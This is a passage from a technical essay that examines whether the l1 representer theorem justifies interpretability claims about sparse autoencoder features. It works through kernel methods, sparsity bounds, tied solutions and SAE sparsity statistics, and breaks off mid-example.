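# Does the l1 representer theorem support interpretability claims about sparse autoencoder features?

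## The two sparse methods and the inference between them

The l1 representer theorem concerns problems in which someone fits a function to data with a penalty on the size of every coefficient. It guarantees that such a problem has a solution with finitely many terms, at most as many as there are data points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, hoping to break those states into pieces a person can understand. The first SAEs for language models used the same kind of penalty, so someone might cite the theorem to support claims about SAE features. Whether it does support them depends on an argument with several steps, and following those steps requires understanding both methods.

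### Learning with a kernel and an l1 penalty

Suppose someone has n measurements, a value y₁ at the point x₁, a value y₂ at x₂ and so on, and wants a function f that comes close to those values and predicts sensibly in between. A kernel is a function K of two points. The exponential kernel, K(s, t) = e^(−|s − t|), equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Fix the first argument at a point x, and what remains, K(x, ·), is a function of the other argument alone: a peak centred on x. This is a kernel evaluation, and x is its centre. The learned function is a weighted sum of such peaks:

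f = c₁K(x₁, ·) + c₂K(x₂, ·) + …

The standard way to choose f adds to the error on the data a penalty on the size of f, which one measures with a squared, l2-type norm. The best f then generally has a peak at every data point, as Song, Zhang and Hickernell (2011), in *Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces with the l1 Norm*, point out. A thousand measurements give a thousand-term formula. For the sake of economy they wanted most of the coefficients to vanish, so they built function spaces in which the penalty is

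μ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

for some constant μ. This is an l1 penalty: a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. With a squared error, statisticians know the method as the lasso. The peaks are its atoms, the building blocks from which a sparse solution takes a few. How few depends on the function space as well as the penalty. Wang, Xu and Yan (2023), in *Sparse Representer Theorems for Learning in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, looked for conditions under which a solution needs fewer kernel terms than there are data points.

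### Why l1 produces zeros and l2 does not

An example with two coefficients shows how an l1 constraint can make a coefficient exactly zero. In this example, the best values without a penalty are (3, 0.4), and the error grows with the squared distance from that point. If |c₁| + |c₂| can be at most 2.5, the allowed points form a diamond with its corners on the axes. If the ordinary length of the vector (c₁, c₂) can be at most 2.5, they form a disc. The best allowed values are where a circle growing around (3, 0.4) first touches the allowed region. It touches the disc at about (2.48, 0.33), where both coefficients are nonzero, and the diamond at the corner (2.5, 0), where the second coefficient is exactly zero.

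An l1 penalty falls by as much when a coefficient shrinks from 0.01 to zero as it does for any other reduction of 0.01, so a coefficient that does little for the fit is not worth keeping. A squared penalty is already close to zero when a coefficient is small, so there is no gain in removing the rest of it.

The circle does not always meet the diamond at a corner. If it is centred at (3, 2.8) instead, they meet partway along an edge, at (1.35, 1.15), where neither coordinate is zero. An l1 penalty favours zeros, but how many it yields depends on the data and the size of the penalty.

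Both penalties are convex, and so is the squared error when f depends linearly on its coefficients. A function is convex if the straight chord between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global minimum. If p were a local minimum and some distant point q were lower, the chord from p to q would slope downward. The function lies on or below that chord, so it would have lower values right next to p, and p could not be a local minimum. An algorithm that moves only downhill therefore cannot get stuck above the true minimum. Many solutions may still be equally good, some sparse and some not. That is why the theorem guarantees that at least one solution has few terms but does not describe the others.

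### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

A language model processes text in small chunks called tokens, and at each layer it turns each token into a list of numbers called the activation vector. Reading this vector one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

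One explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, the first minus the second. A positive number means the first is present, and a negative number means the second is. This works well when the features are rare, because it fails only when both occur together and cancel. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and a simple nonlinear readout recovers about 99% of the variance of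 each feature, compared with half for the best linear readout.

Superposition in full-sized networks is less certain. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", though Bricken and colleagues became more confident in some version of the hypothesis after their own experiments. A neuron can also respond to several features for other reasons. Shi and colleagues note that a network could store two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features without superposition.

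Still, if the hypothesis is roughly right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large unknown stock, and the job is to find the stock. An SAE attempts this in two steps. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

where ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

x̂ = Wz + b

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the average of

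‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its rebuilt version. The second is an l1 penalty on z.

The columns of W are the atoms of an SAE, and together they form its dictionary. The vector z is the code for x. A latent, or SAE feature, is one entry of the code together with the corresponding column of W. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on about 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms, and studied one with 4,096 atoms most closely.

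They also held every column of W at length one, because the penalty would be nearly meaningless without some such rule. Doubling the length of every column and halving every entry of the code leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this shrinks the penalty towards zero without making the code any sparser. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) normalised their dictionary for the same reason, but they used a single matrix, with the decoder as the transpose of the encoder.

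### The argument in four premises

Comparing the kernel problem with the SAE objective suggests an argument that nobody seems to have published in full. The version here is reconstructed from claims that different people make separately, and none of them should be held responsible for the parts they didn't claim.

1. Problems with an l1 penalty have solutions with few atoms.
2. An SAE is such a problem.
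3. The atoms so selected are the right ones, that is, the directions in which the network actually stores its features.
4. A sparse decomposition into the right atoms is interpretable.

If all four hold, SAE features are interpretable, and a theorem stands at the start of the chain.

Song and colleagues assert the first premise in the opening sentence of their paper, calling it widely known that l1 regularisation "yields sparsity in the resulting minimizer". This is a fair description of a tendency, and the diamond shows why it occurs. For the problems it covers, a representer theorem gives a definite bound rather than a tendency.

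For the second premise, Bricken and colleagues write that the search for many directions with sparse activations is "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning". Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses SAEs through an l1-penalised dictionary-learning problem, an idealised target that a real SAE only approximates. SAEs therefore share the l1 penalty with the kernel method, but generally not its convexity. A kernel method fixes its kernel in advance and looks for coefficients, whereas an SAE has to find both the atoms and the coefficients, which are multiplied together in its reconstruction. Dorrell recovers a convex problem only for very wide dictionaries, and describes that setting as unrealistic.

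Cunningham and colleagues state the third premise almost word for word: "reconstruction with an ℓ1 penalty can recover the ground-truth features". They cite one empirical and one theoretical work in support. The word "can" matters because recovery is not guaranteed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, offers sparse recovery only as an intuition about SAEs, because the classical results assume a dictionary known beforehand. Zhao also notes that if two features always occur together in the data, an objective that rewards reconstruction cannot reliably separate them. The premise also assumes that right atoms exist. Bricken and colleagues declined to take a position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

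The fourth premise usually appears in a shortened form that skips the third. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) describes the sparsity constraint, typically an l1 penalty, and continues, "This leads to features that are more interpretable and disentangled." *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which defends SAEs as tools for discovery, makes a more careful claim. It notes that a whole corpus covers many concepts while a single sentence touches only a few, and reports that codes matching this pattern often have latents that capture one concept each. This observation about trained SAEs may well be a good reason to expect readable latents, but it does not rely on a theorem.

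The shortened form is also false as a general rule. Bricken and colleagues at first tried to avoid SAEs by training language models whose own neurons fire very sparsely, in the extreme case only one at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to mixtures of things. They explain this with an example of four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token, and a model with a single on-off neuron. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so the model does better when the neuron mixes features. The example does not count directly against SAEs, because they train on squared reconstruction error, which need not create this incentive. But it shows that sparsity alone is not enough, and that premise 4 needs the words "the right atoms".

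### Three meanings of "interpretable"

The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous. Calling a latent interpretable may mean that it has a human-readable label, that it matches a variable the model uses, or that it has the causal role people ascribe to it. A latent that Bricken and colleagues describe as a feature for Arabic script illustrates all three meanings.

The label is a claim about when the latent fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% at its highest activations. The latent does not fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead, but "Arabic script" is still a good description of what activates it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label that rests only on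 a few striking examples as much weaker evidence. They want a description to hold up on difficult near-misses and to distinguish the latent from similar ones.

A good label does not establish that the model uses the variable. An SAE could pick up a pattern such as Arabic text from the data passing through a network, even if the network does nothing with it. Bricken and colleagues raised this concern, and their own comparison supports it. They trained an SAE on an untrained transformer with random weights, and automated scoring gave its latents a higher median score than those from the trained model. Many of the random model's latents fired for a single token, which makes them easy to describe. Scoring by hand favoured the trained model's latents, but the rubric also included effects on the output.

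Causal claims need interventions. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, as the label would suggest. This is much better evidence than a label, but even a successful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and others in which the edited direction combines two parts. One part tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes a signal from the first part to the second, which changes the model's answer through a route the model did not use without the edit.

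The mathematics bears more directly on some of these claims than on others. The SAE objective contains a reconstruction error and a penalty, and neither depends on what later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because downstream effects can then serve as an independent check on the features. But it limits the four-premise argument, because a theorem about the minimisers of that objective could at most show, with premise 3, that a latent lines up with one of the directions that make up the activations. It cannot show what the rest of the network does with that direction.

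## What the l1 representer theorem guarantees

The first premise of the argument is that problems with an l1 penalty have solutions with few atoms. Several theorems guarantee solutions with at most as many atoms as data points, but they differ in which kernels they cover and where the centres can lie. The best-known representer theorem is about the squared penalty instead, and its proof takes only a few lines.

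### The Hilbert-space theorem

Kimeldorf and Wahba published the squared-penalty theorem in 1971, and Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola generalised it in 2001. In *A unifying representer theorem for inverse problems and machine learning*, Unser (2020) calls the generalised version the foundation for most kernel methods in machine learning.

The theorem applies to a Hilbert space of functions, which is a space with an inner product ⟨f, g⟩. The inner product gives each function a length ‖f‖, and two functions are perpendicular when their inner product is zero. The kernel has to match the space, in the sense that for every function f and every point x

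⟨f, K(x, ·)⟩ = f(x)

The problem is to find the f that minimises

V(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + μφ(‖f‖)

where V measures the error at the n data points and φ is a strictly increasing function, such as the square. The space usually has infinitely many dimensions. According to the theorem, though, every minimiser has the form c₁K(x₁, ·) + … + cₙK(xₙ, ·), so only n numbers remain to be found.

To prove this, we split any candidate f into g + h, where g is a sum of kernel evaluations at the data points and h is perpendicular to all of them. The value of h at a data point xⱼ is ⟨h, K(xⱼ, ·)⟩, which is zero, so h has no effect on the error. By Pythagoras, ‖f‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖h‖², so any nonzero h increases the norm of f. Removing it would lower the penalty without changing the error, so h must be zero in any minimiser.

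The theorem guarantees finitely many terms, which is not the same as few. With a squared error and a squared penalty, the coefficients are

c = (K + μI)⁻¹y

where K is now the matrix of kernel values between data points and I is the identity matrix. Nothing in this formula favours zeros. Suppose there are two data points, 0.69 apart, so that the exponential kernel between them equals 1/2. The measured values are 3 and y₂, and μ is 0.5. The second coefficient works out as 0.75(y₂ − 1), which is zero only if y₂ is exactly 1. If an l1 penalty with the same μ replaces the squared one, the second coefficient is zero for every y₂ between 0.75 and about 1.58.

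### Centres at the data points

Song and colleagues wanted the same reduction to n numbers for the l1 penalty. Their space contains every function of the form

f = Σ cₜK(t, ·)

whose coefficients have a finite absolute sum, and that sum is the norm of f. The centres t can be anywhere, not only at the data points. This norm does not come from an inner product, so Pythagoras is not available and the proof above fails. A peak somewhere between the data points might now be the cheapest way to fit them. Whether it is depends on the kernel, and Song and colleagues call a kernel admissible if it meets four conditions:

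- (A1) For any distinct points, the matrix of kernel values between them is invertible. Kernel evaluations at the data points can then match any measured values, in exactly one way.
- (A2) The kernel is bounded.
- (A3) No infinite combination of kernel evaluations, with coefficients whose absolute sum is finite, cancels to zero everywhere unless all the coefficients are zero. Otherwise one function would have several different costs.
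- (A4) Take any data points and a kernel evaluation with its centre at some new point. The combination of kernel evaluations at the data points that matches its values there has coefficients whose absolute sum is at most 1.

If the kernel is admissible, for any continuous error V, convex or not, and any continuous, non-decreasing φ that grows without limit, at least one minimiser has the form c₁K(x₁, ·) + … + cₙK(xₙ, ·). Song and colleagues also proved that their construction has these properties only if the kernel is admissible.

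The theorem depends mainly on condition (A4). A peak with coefficient 1 at a new point adds 1 to the penalty. If the condition holds, peaks at the data points can reproduce its values there with a total penalty of at most 1. Replacing each off-data peak of any function in the space this way leaves the error unchanged and does not raise the penalty. Restricting the centres to the data points therefore does not worsen the best achievable combination of error and penalty. If the condition fails for some new point t, the measurements could be the values of K(t, ·) at the data points. The single peak at t then fits them exactly with a penalty of 1, while the only exact fit using peaks at the data points has a larger penalty.

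The condition is easy to test on two data points with a new centre midway between them. In the table, d is the distance between the kernel's two arguments.

| Kernel | Data points | New centre | Cost of the replacement | Condition (A4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−d) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.887 | holds |
| Brownian bridge, min(s, t) − st | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.000 | holds |
| Inverse multiquadric, 1/√(1 + d²) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.048 | fails |
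| Gaussian, e^(−d²) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.139 | fails |

A single set of points where the coefficients' absolute values sum to more than 1 rules a kernel out, but a sum below 1 for one set doesn't show that the condition holds for others. Song and colleagues proved (A4) in general for the exponential kernel on the line and for the Brownian bridge kernel on the interval from 0 to 1. For both kernels, only the data points immediately on either side of the new centre receive nonzero coefficients, which makes the sum easy to check. They found the two failures by numerical experiment. The sinc kernel, sin(πd)/(πd), already fails at (A3).

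This version of the theorem excludes the Gaussian, one of the most common kernels in practice, so Song and colleagues also considered raising the limit in (A4) from 1 to some larger number β. The best function with its centres at the data points, under a penalty of μ, then does no worse than the best function in the whole space under a penalty of βμ. Their estimates of prediction error still work if β stays bounded as n grows, or if it grows more slowly than √n by a margin that depends on the kernel and the input space. For some kernels, β stays bounded when the data are evenly spread, but for several other common kernels, the bound they cite for β is a multiple of √n, which is too weak for those estimates. In either case, the relaxed result is no longer an exact statement about the minimiser.

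A sequel by Song and Zhang (2011), *Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces with the ℓ1 Norm II*, extends the space to continuous blends of kernel evaluations as well as sums. They proved that (A4) is still exactly what it takes to keep the centres at the data points. Their proof works by duality, which means finding a lower bound on the cost of any exact fit and then meeting it. Give each data point xⱼ a weight wⱼ, and score every possible centre t by

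g(t) = w₁K(t, x₁) + … + wₙK(t, xₙ)

If a function Σ cₜK(t, ·) fits the data exactly, then w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ equals Σ cₜg(t), where g(t) is the score at t. If no score exceeds 1 in size, w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ is therefore a lower bound on Σ |cₜ| for every exact fit. We can choose the weights so that each data point has a score of +1 or −1, matching the sign of its coefficient in the fit that uses only the data points. Under (A4), the largest score occurs at a data point, so no score exceeds 1 in size and the bound holds. The bound equals Σ |cₜ| for the fit that uses only the data points, so no exact fit has a smaller sum.

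### Centres that can move

The Gaussian's failure also shows that keeping the centres at the data points can make the solution less sparse. If the measured value is 0.779 at both 0 and 1, a single Gaussian peak at 0.5, where there is no data, fits both with an l1 norm of 1. With centres at the data points, an exact fit takes two peaks and has an l1 norm of 1.139.

A more general theorem covers such cases. *On Representer Theorems and Convex Regularization* (Boyer, Chambolle and colleagues, 2018) considers a penalty on measures, which are distributions of positive and negative weight over the possible centres. The penalty is the total absolute weight, which equals the l1 norm when the weight sits at separate points. If a problem with m measurements has a solution, it has one whose weight sits at no more than m points. For a kernel problem, this gives a minimiser with no more kernel evaluations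 than data points and with centres that can be anywhere, without requiring (A4). Wang and colleagues work with kernels whose evaluations can approximate every continuous function that tends to zero at infinity, and they show that the Gaussian is one of them.

Boyer and colleagues trace the result to a 1948 paper by Zuhovickii, who proved that a solution of this form exists. In 1975, Fisher and Jerome proved that every extreme point of the set of solutions has this form. An extreme point is one that does not lie between two other points of the set, so a square's only extreme points are its corners. Fisher and Jerome's result is much stronger because, under mild conditions, the extreme points determine the whole set. As far as Boyer and colleagues know, Unser, Fageot and Ward were the first to call such a result in this field a representer theorem, in 2017.

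The same theorem covers penalties on something computed from the function, such as its second derivative. If the penalty is the total amount of bending, the atoms are functions with a single kink, and straight lines are not penalized. The theorem then gives a broken line as a solution. A broken line fitted to m data points needs at most m − 2 kinks, because a straight line can fit two of the points.

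The theorem requires that a solution exists and that the set of solutions has an extreme point, and either condition can fail. For example, the second fails when we look for an ordinary function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose integral is 1, with the integral of its absolute value as the penalty. Every non-negative function with integral 1 is a solution, and each is the average of two other solutions. The set therefore has no extreme points, and the theorem does not give the one-atom solution that a single measurement would suggest. A single spike of zero width would be extreme, but it is not an ordinary function. This is a reason to work with measures, which include such spikes.

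### Why the count stops at the number of data points

When the atoms form a finite list, the proof needs only linear algebra. Suppose there are n measurements and a solution uses more than n atoms. Each atom contributes a vector of n numbers, one for each measurement. More than n such vectors cannot be linearly independent, so some combination v of the active atoms, with coefficients not all zero, contributes nothing to any measurement.

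Adding or subtracting a small multiple of v does not change the code's fit. If the multiple is small enough that no coefficient changes sign, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values rises in one direction by as much as it falls in the other. The code is already optimal, so the sum cannot fall in either direction and must stay constant. Both new codes are therefore also solutions, and the original lies halfway between them, which means it is not an extreme point. So every extreme solution has at most n atoms.

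We can also use this argument to find such a solution. We move along v until some coefficient reaches zero, drop that atom, and repeat while more than n atoms remain.

Boyer and colleagues generalise this to any convex penalty R. Their basic problem is to minimise R(u) over all u with Φu = y, where Φ is a linear map that produces m measurements. The ball of R, or more generally its level set, is the set of all u whose penalty is no higher than the optimal one. Under some technical conditions, and except when the penalty plays no role, each extreme point of the solution set is a weighted average of at most m extreme points of the ball.

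The proof works the same way. Let p be an extreme solution, and collect all the directions in which one can move a little way from p, both forwards and backwards, without leaving the ball. Each of these directions must change the measurements, since otherwise p would lie between two other solutions. So at most m of them are independent. In fact, at most m − 1 are. If there were m, one could take a small step from p towards a candidate with a lower penalty, then use these directions to restore the measurements, which would give a solution with a lower penalty than the optimum. So p lies on a face of the ball with at most m − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in a bounded convex shape of dimension k is a weighted average of at most k + 1 corners, just as every point of a triangle is an average of its three corners. So p is a weighted average of at most m corners, or atoms.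 Without the step from m to m − 1, the bound would be one atom too high, for example two spikes for a single measurement.

The result also holds for problems that trade error against penalty. If a solution has fitted values y, it must have the smallest penalty of any candidate that produces y, because a candidate with a smaller penalty would have the same error and a lower total. So the theorem for exact fits applies. The error term need not be convex, as long as the solutions with fitted values y include an extreme point. But the measurements must still depend linearly on the unknown, through a map Φ that is fixed in advance.

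The extreme points of the l1 ball are single atoms with a positive or negative sign, which is why l1 problems have solutions with few atoms. Other penalties have other extreme points. The nuclear norm of a matrix, which is the sum of its singular values, leads to solutions that are sums of a few rank-one matrices. The l2 ball is round, so every point on its surface is extreme, and the theorem gives a solution made of one "atom", the solution itself, which is true but useless. Having few atoms is therefore meaningful only when the atoms are simple, which depends on the penalty.

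Boyer and colleagues point out that requiring non-negative coefficients also gives the bound, without an l1 penalty or any other. If the problem of minimising the error under that constraint has a solution, it has one with at most m nonzero coefficients. They remark that this may surprise some readers, since the l1 norm is the usual way to promote sparsity.

### An example with tied solutions

The theorem's bound on the number of atoms applies only to extreme solutions, as a small example illustrates. The dictionary has atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), and the target is (1, 1). The target's two coordinates correspond to two data points, so the bound is two atoms.

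The codes that reproduce the target exactly are those of the form (1 − t, 1 − t, 2t). For t between 0 and 1, the absolute sum is

(1 − t) + (1 − t) + 2t = 2

All of these codes are optimal. The coordinates of each atom add up to 1 and those of the target add up to 2, so the coefficients of any code must add up to 2, and the sum of their absolute values cannot be smaller. At t = 0 the code is (1, 1, 0), which uses two atoms. At t = 1 it is (0, 0, 2), which uses one. The codes in between, such as (0.5, 0.5, 1), use all three.

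The solutions form a line segment, and only its two ends, the extreme points, obey the bound of two atoms. The three-atom codes between them also attain the minimum, so an algorithm that stops as soon as it reaches the minimum could return one. The l1 penalty doesn't distinguish between the one-atom and two-atom solutions either, since it equals 2 for both.

The tie remains when some reconstruction error is allowed. If the objective is the squared error plus 0.2 times the absolute sum, the best reconstruction is (0.9, 0.9), and every code (0.9(1 − t), 0.9(1 − t), 1.8t) produces it with the same objective value.

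The tie depends on the length of the third atom, which is 0.71. If we rescale it to length 1, like the others, it becomes (0.71, 0.71). The one-atom code then has an l1 norm of 1.41, while the two-atom code still has a norm of 2, so the one-atom code is the only solution. A rule about the lengths of the atoms can therefore determine which atoms appear in the solution.

### A tighter bound, and the strength of the penalty

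The number of data points is often a weak bound on the number of atoms, and Wang and colleagues use the data to tighten it. Their method starts from the same kind of weights and scores as the duality proof above. If the weights give the best possible lower bound, only atoms with a score of +1 or −1 can appear in an optimal solution, since any other atom would push the objective above the bound. The measurements of each of these candidate atoms form a column of a matrix, and an extreme solution has at most as many atoms as the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The rank cannot exceed the number of data points and may be smaller.

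In the dictionary with three atoms of length 1, the weights (0.71, 0.71) are optimal and give the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) a score of 0.71 each, and the diagonal atom a score of 1. Only the diagonal atom is a candidate, so the rank is 1 and the bound is exact. However, the weights (1, 0.41) are also optimal and give two atoms a score of 1, so the rank is 2, although the problem and its solution are the same.

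Wang and colleagues give an example of this with two measurements of an infinite sequence. The only solution has a single nonzero entry, but the bound is 2 or 1 depending on which optimal weights one picks. The bound is also hard to use as a forecast, because computing it requires solving the dual problem first.

They also examine how sparsity depends on the penalty constant μ. For a squared error, their condition compares each atom with the residual, the part of the data the solution leaves unexplained. If an atom is in the solution, twice its inner product with the residual must equal μ in size and have the same sign as the atom's coefficient. If an atom is outside the solution, the size of that quantity must be no larger than μ. A larger μ makes the condition for leaving an atom out easier to meet.

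The two data points from the start of the section illustrate this. Suppose the exponential kernel between them is again 1/2, the measured values are 3 and 2, and the l1 penalty has weight μ, with the centres at the data points. When μ is below 3, both coefficients are positive, and they shrink steadily as μ grows until the second reaches zero at μ = 3. Between 3 and 8 only the first term remains, and from 8 onwards the best function is zero everywhere. The representer theorem gives a bound of two terms for every μ. The sparsity comes from the size of the penalty, and a larger penalty makes the fit worse.

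When the function must fit the data exactly and the kernel is admissible, at least one of the fits with the smallest l1 penalty has its centres at the data points. Condition (A1) allows only one exact fit with those centres, and its coefficients are K⁻¹y. With the exponential kernel, the squared (l2) penalty gives exactly the same function, so the l1 penalty has no advantage here, and in general all n terms remain.

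### What remains open

The theorem does not guarantee a unique solution. In a Hilbert space, a convex error with a squared penalty has only one minimiser, but Unser notes that uniqueness is usually lost in spaces such as the space of measures. If the error is strictly convex, as the squared error is, all solutions have the same fitted values. If two solutions had different fitted values, the sum of error and penalty would be lower at their midpoint, so neither would be a minimiser. All solutions therefore have the same error and the same penalty. They can still use different atoms, and the atoms are what someone would want to interpret.

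Two codes that minimize the l1 norm for the same target can have no atoms in common, even when all atoms have length 1. Take the four atoms (0.6, 0, 0.8), (−0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8), and the target (0, 0, 1.6). The first two atoms add up to the target, and so do the last two. Both codes have an l1 norm of 2, which is the minimum. Both also use two atoms, which is below the bound of three, so counting atoms does not help to choose between them.

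The theorem also does not guarantee, in general, fewer atoms than data points. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the target (1, 1), an exact fit needs both atoms. Solutions to real problems often use far fewer atoms than the bound allows, but the theorem does not explain why. Song and colleagues tested their method on 200 noisy measurements of a function made of five exponential peaks. They chose the penalty constant that brought the learned function closest to the true one, and repeated the test 50 times for each of three kinds of noise. The squared penalty used all 200 terms every time. The l1 penalty, for which the theorem allows up to 200 terms, used between 13 and 15 on average and never more than 25, and its error was about half as large.

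The learned function in the experiment is a good approximation, but its terms do not match the parts of the true function one to one. The true function has five peaks, and the learned one has about fourteen. Noise accounts for only some of the difference. If the 200 evenly spaced points include both ends of the interval, three of the five true centres fall between data points. The method can only approximate each of those peaks with two neighbouring ones, so even an exact fit to noise-free data would use eight terms. Finding the atoms that generated the data requires further conditions, for instance on how similar the atoms are to one another.

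The atoms can only come from the family that someone chose when setting up the problem. Boyer and colleagues suggest designing a penalty by choosing the kind of building block the solution should have, then using the convex hull of those blocks, the smallest convex set that contains them, as the penalty's unit ball. The theorem still holds if someone fits exponential peaks to a staircase, and they will get a finite sum of exponential peaks, at most one for each data point.

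## What is sparse in a sparse autoencoder

A kernel method learns one function with one list of coefficients, and the representer theorem bounds how many of them are nonzero. An SAE produces a separate code for every activation vector, so calling it sparse can mean that the whole solution uses few atoms, that few latents fire on each input, or that each latent fires on few inputs. Any test of Premise 2, that an SAE is the kind of problem the theorem covers, must distinguish these meanings.

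### Three counts

Suppose an SAE has four latents and is run on four inputs. If each input activates a different latent, the SAE uses four atoms, one latent fires per input, and each latent fires on a quarter of the inputs. If all four inputs activate the same latent, one latent still fires per input, but the SAE uses only one atom, which is active on every input. The second SAE is sparser by number of atoms, although it is nearly useless.

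The theorem bounds the number of atoms in the whole solution. Papers on SAEs usually report L0, the number of latents that fire on one input, averaged over inputs. Many also report density, the fraction of inputs on which a given latent fires. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) gives both for twelve SAEs with 24,576 latents each. Bloom trained them on the residual stream of GPT-2 small (the running total to which each layer adds its output) with an l1 penalty. In his experience, latents that fire on more than one token in a hundred tend to be uninterpretable, and in a good SAE most latents fire on fewer than one in a thousand.

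The two methods have opposite goals for the number of atoms. Song and colleagues wanted most kernel terms to vanish, whereas Bloom treats a latent that never fires as lost capacity. In six of his SAEs, practically every latent was alive.

The average L0 is the sum of all the latents' densities. The SAE for layer 8 has an L0 of 65, so its average latent fires on about one token in 375. Latents that fire on fewer than one token in a thousand can contribute at most 25 of the 65, so more frequent latents must account for at least 40. Some latents can therefore fire very often even when L0 is low.

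### One activation and a frozen dictionary

Training an SAE is not a convex problem, but suppose training is over. Freeze the decoder, take one activation vector x with d entries, and look for the non-negative code z that minimises

‖x − b − Wz‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

This is a lasso problem, which is convex. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes SAE training as an attempt to approximate the lasso solution in a single pass.

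Premise 2 is true in this restricted setting. The columns of W replace the kernel evaluations, and the d entries of x replace the n measured values. By the linear algebra of the previous section, some optimal code therefore has at most d active latents, regardless of the number of training tokens.

For GPT-2 small, d is 768. The table compares the bound with L0 in Bloom's SAEs and in one SAE from *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024). The last row is a recent large SAE from *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026).

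| Model and layer | Source | Latents | Bound (d) | L0 | L0 as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | Bloom | 24,576 | 768 | 12.2 | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | Bloom | 24,576 | 768 | 71.1 | 9.3% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | O'Neill and colleagues | 16,896 | 768 | 35.7 | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, every layer | Qwen Team | about 80,000 | 5,120 | 50 or 100 | 1% or 2% |

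None of these SAEs has an L0 near the bound. The two for layer 9 of GPT-2 small have L0 values that differ by a factor of two, although the theorem gives both the same bound of 768, so something else must determine L0.

### Where the low L0 comes from

L0 depends partly on the strength of the penalty, λ. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) varied λ for crosscoders, which are SAEs that read and reconstruct several activation vectors at once. Their crosscoders took a pair of vectors from two layers of Pythia-1.4B, 4,096 numbers in all. L0 was 2,707 with λ at 0.001, 620 at 0.003, and 63 at 0.01. The theorem's bound was 4,096 in all three cases.

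The data matter too. Bloom used the same λ for all twelve layers, yet L0 rose from 12 in the first to 71 in the tenth. He passes on an explanation from Georg Lang, which is that activations get longer in later layers. If x and its code both grow by a factor a, the reconstruction error grows by a² but the penalty only by a. The objective becomes

a²(‖x − b − Wz‖² + (λ/a)(z₁ + … + zₘ))

if b grows along with them. So doubling the length of the activations has the same effect on the choice of latents as halving λ. This probably isn't the whole story, since the reconstructions also explain less of the variance in most of the later layers, despite the extra latents.

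The choice of training data can also shift L0. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data, selected in different ways, for Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. In one group of runs, L0 was about 86 with randomly selected data and between 63 and 70 with another selection rule.

The Qwen-Scope SAEs have an L0 of 50 or 100 because their designers chose that number and built it into the encoder. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that sparsity in classical signal recovery is an unknown property of the data, whereas in interpretability it is typically a design choice. A low L0 is then evidence of what the designers chose, and the theorem would still hold if L0 were ten times higher.

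### The encoder does not find the optimal code

So far, "the code" has meant the optimal code for the frozen dictionary. A real SAE instead computes its code by passing each input once through the same one-layer encoder. This is called amortised inference, because the encoder learns a general rule during training and the SAE doesn't have to solve a new optimisation problem for each activation. The amortisation gap is the loss from using this rule instead of finding the optimal code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

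Three features in a plane are enough to defeat a one-layer encoder. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

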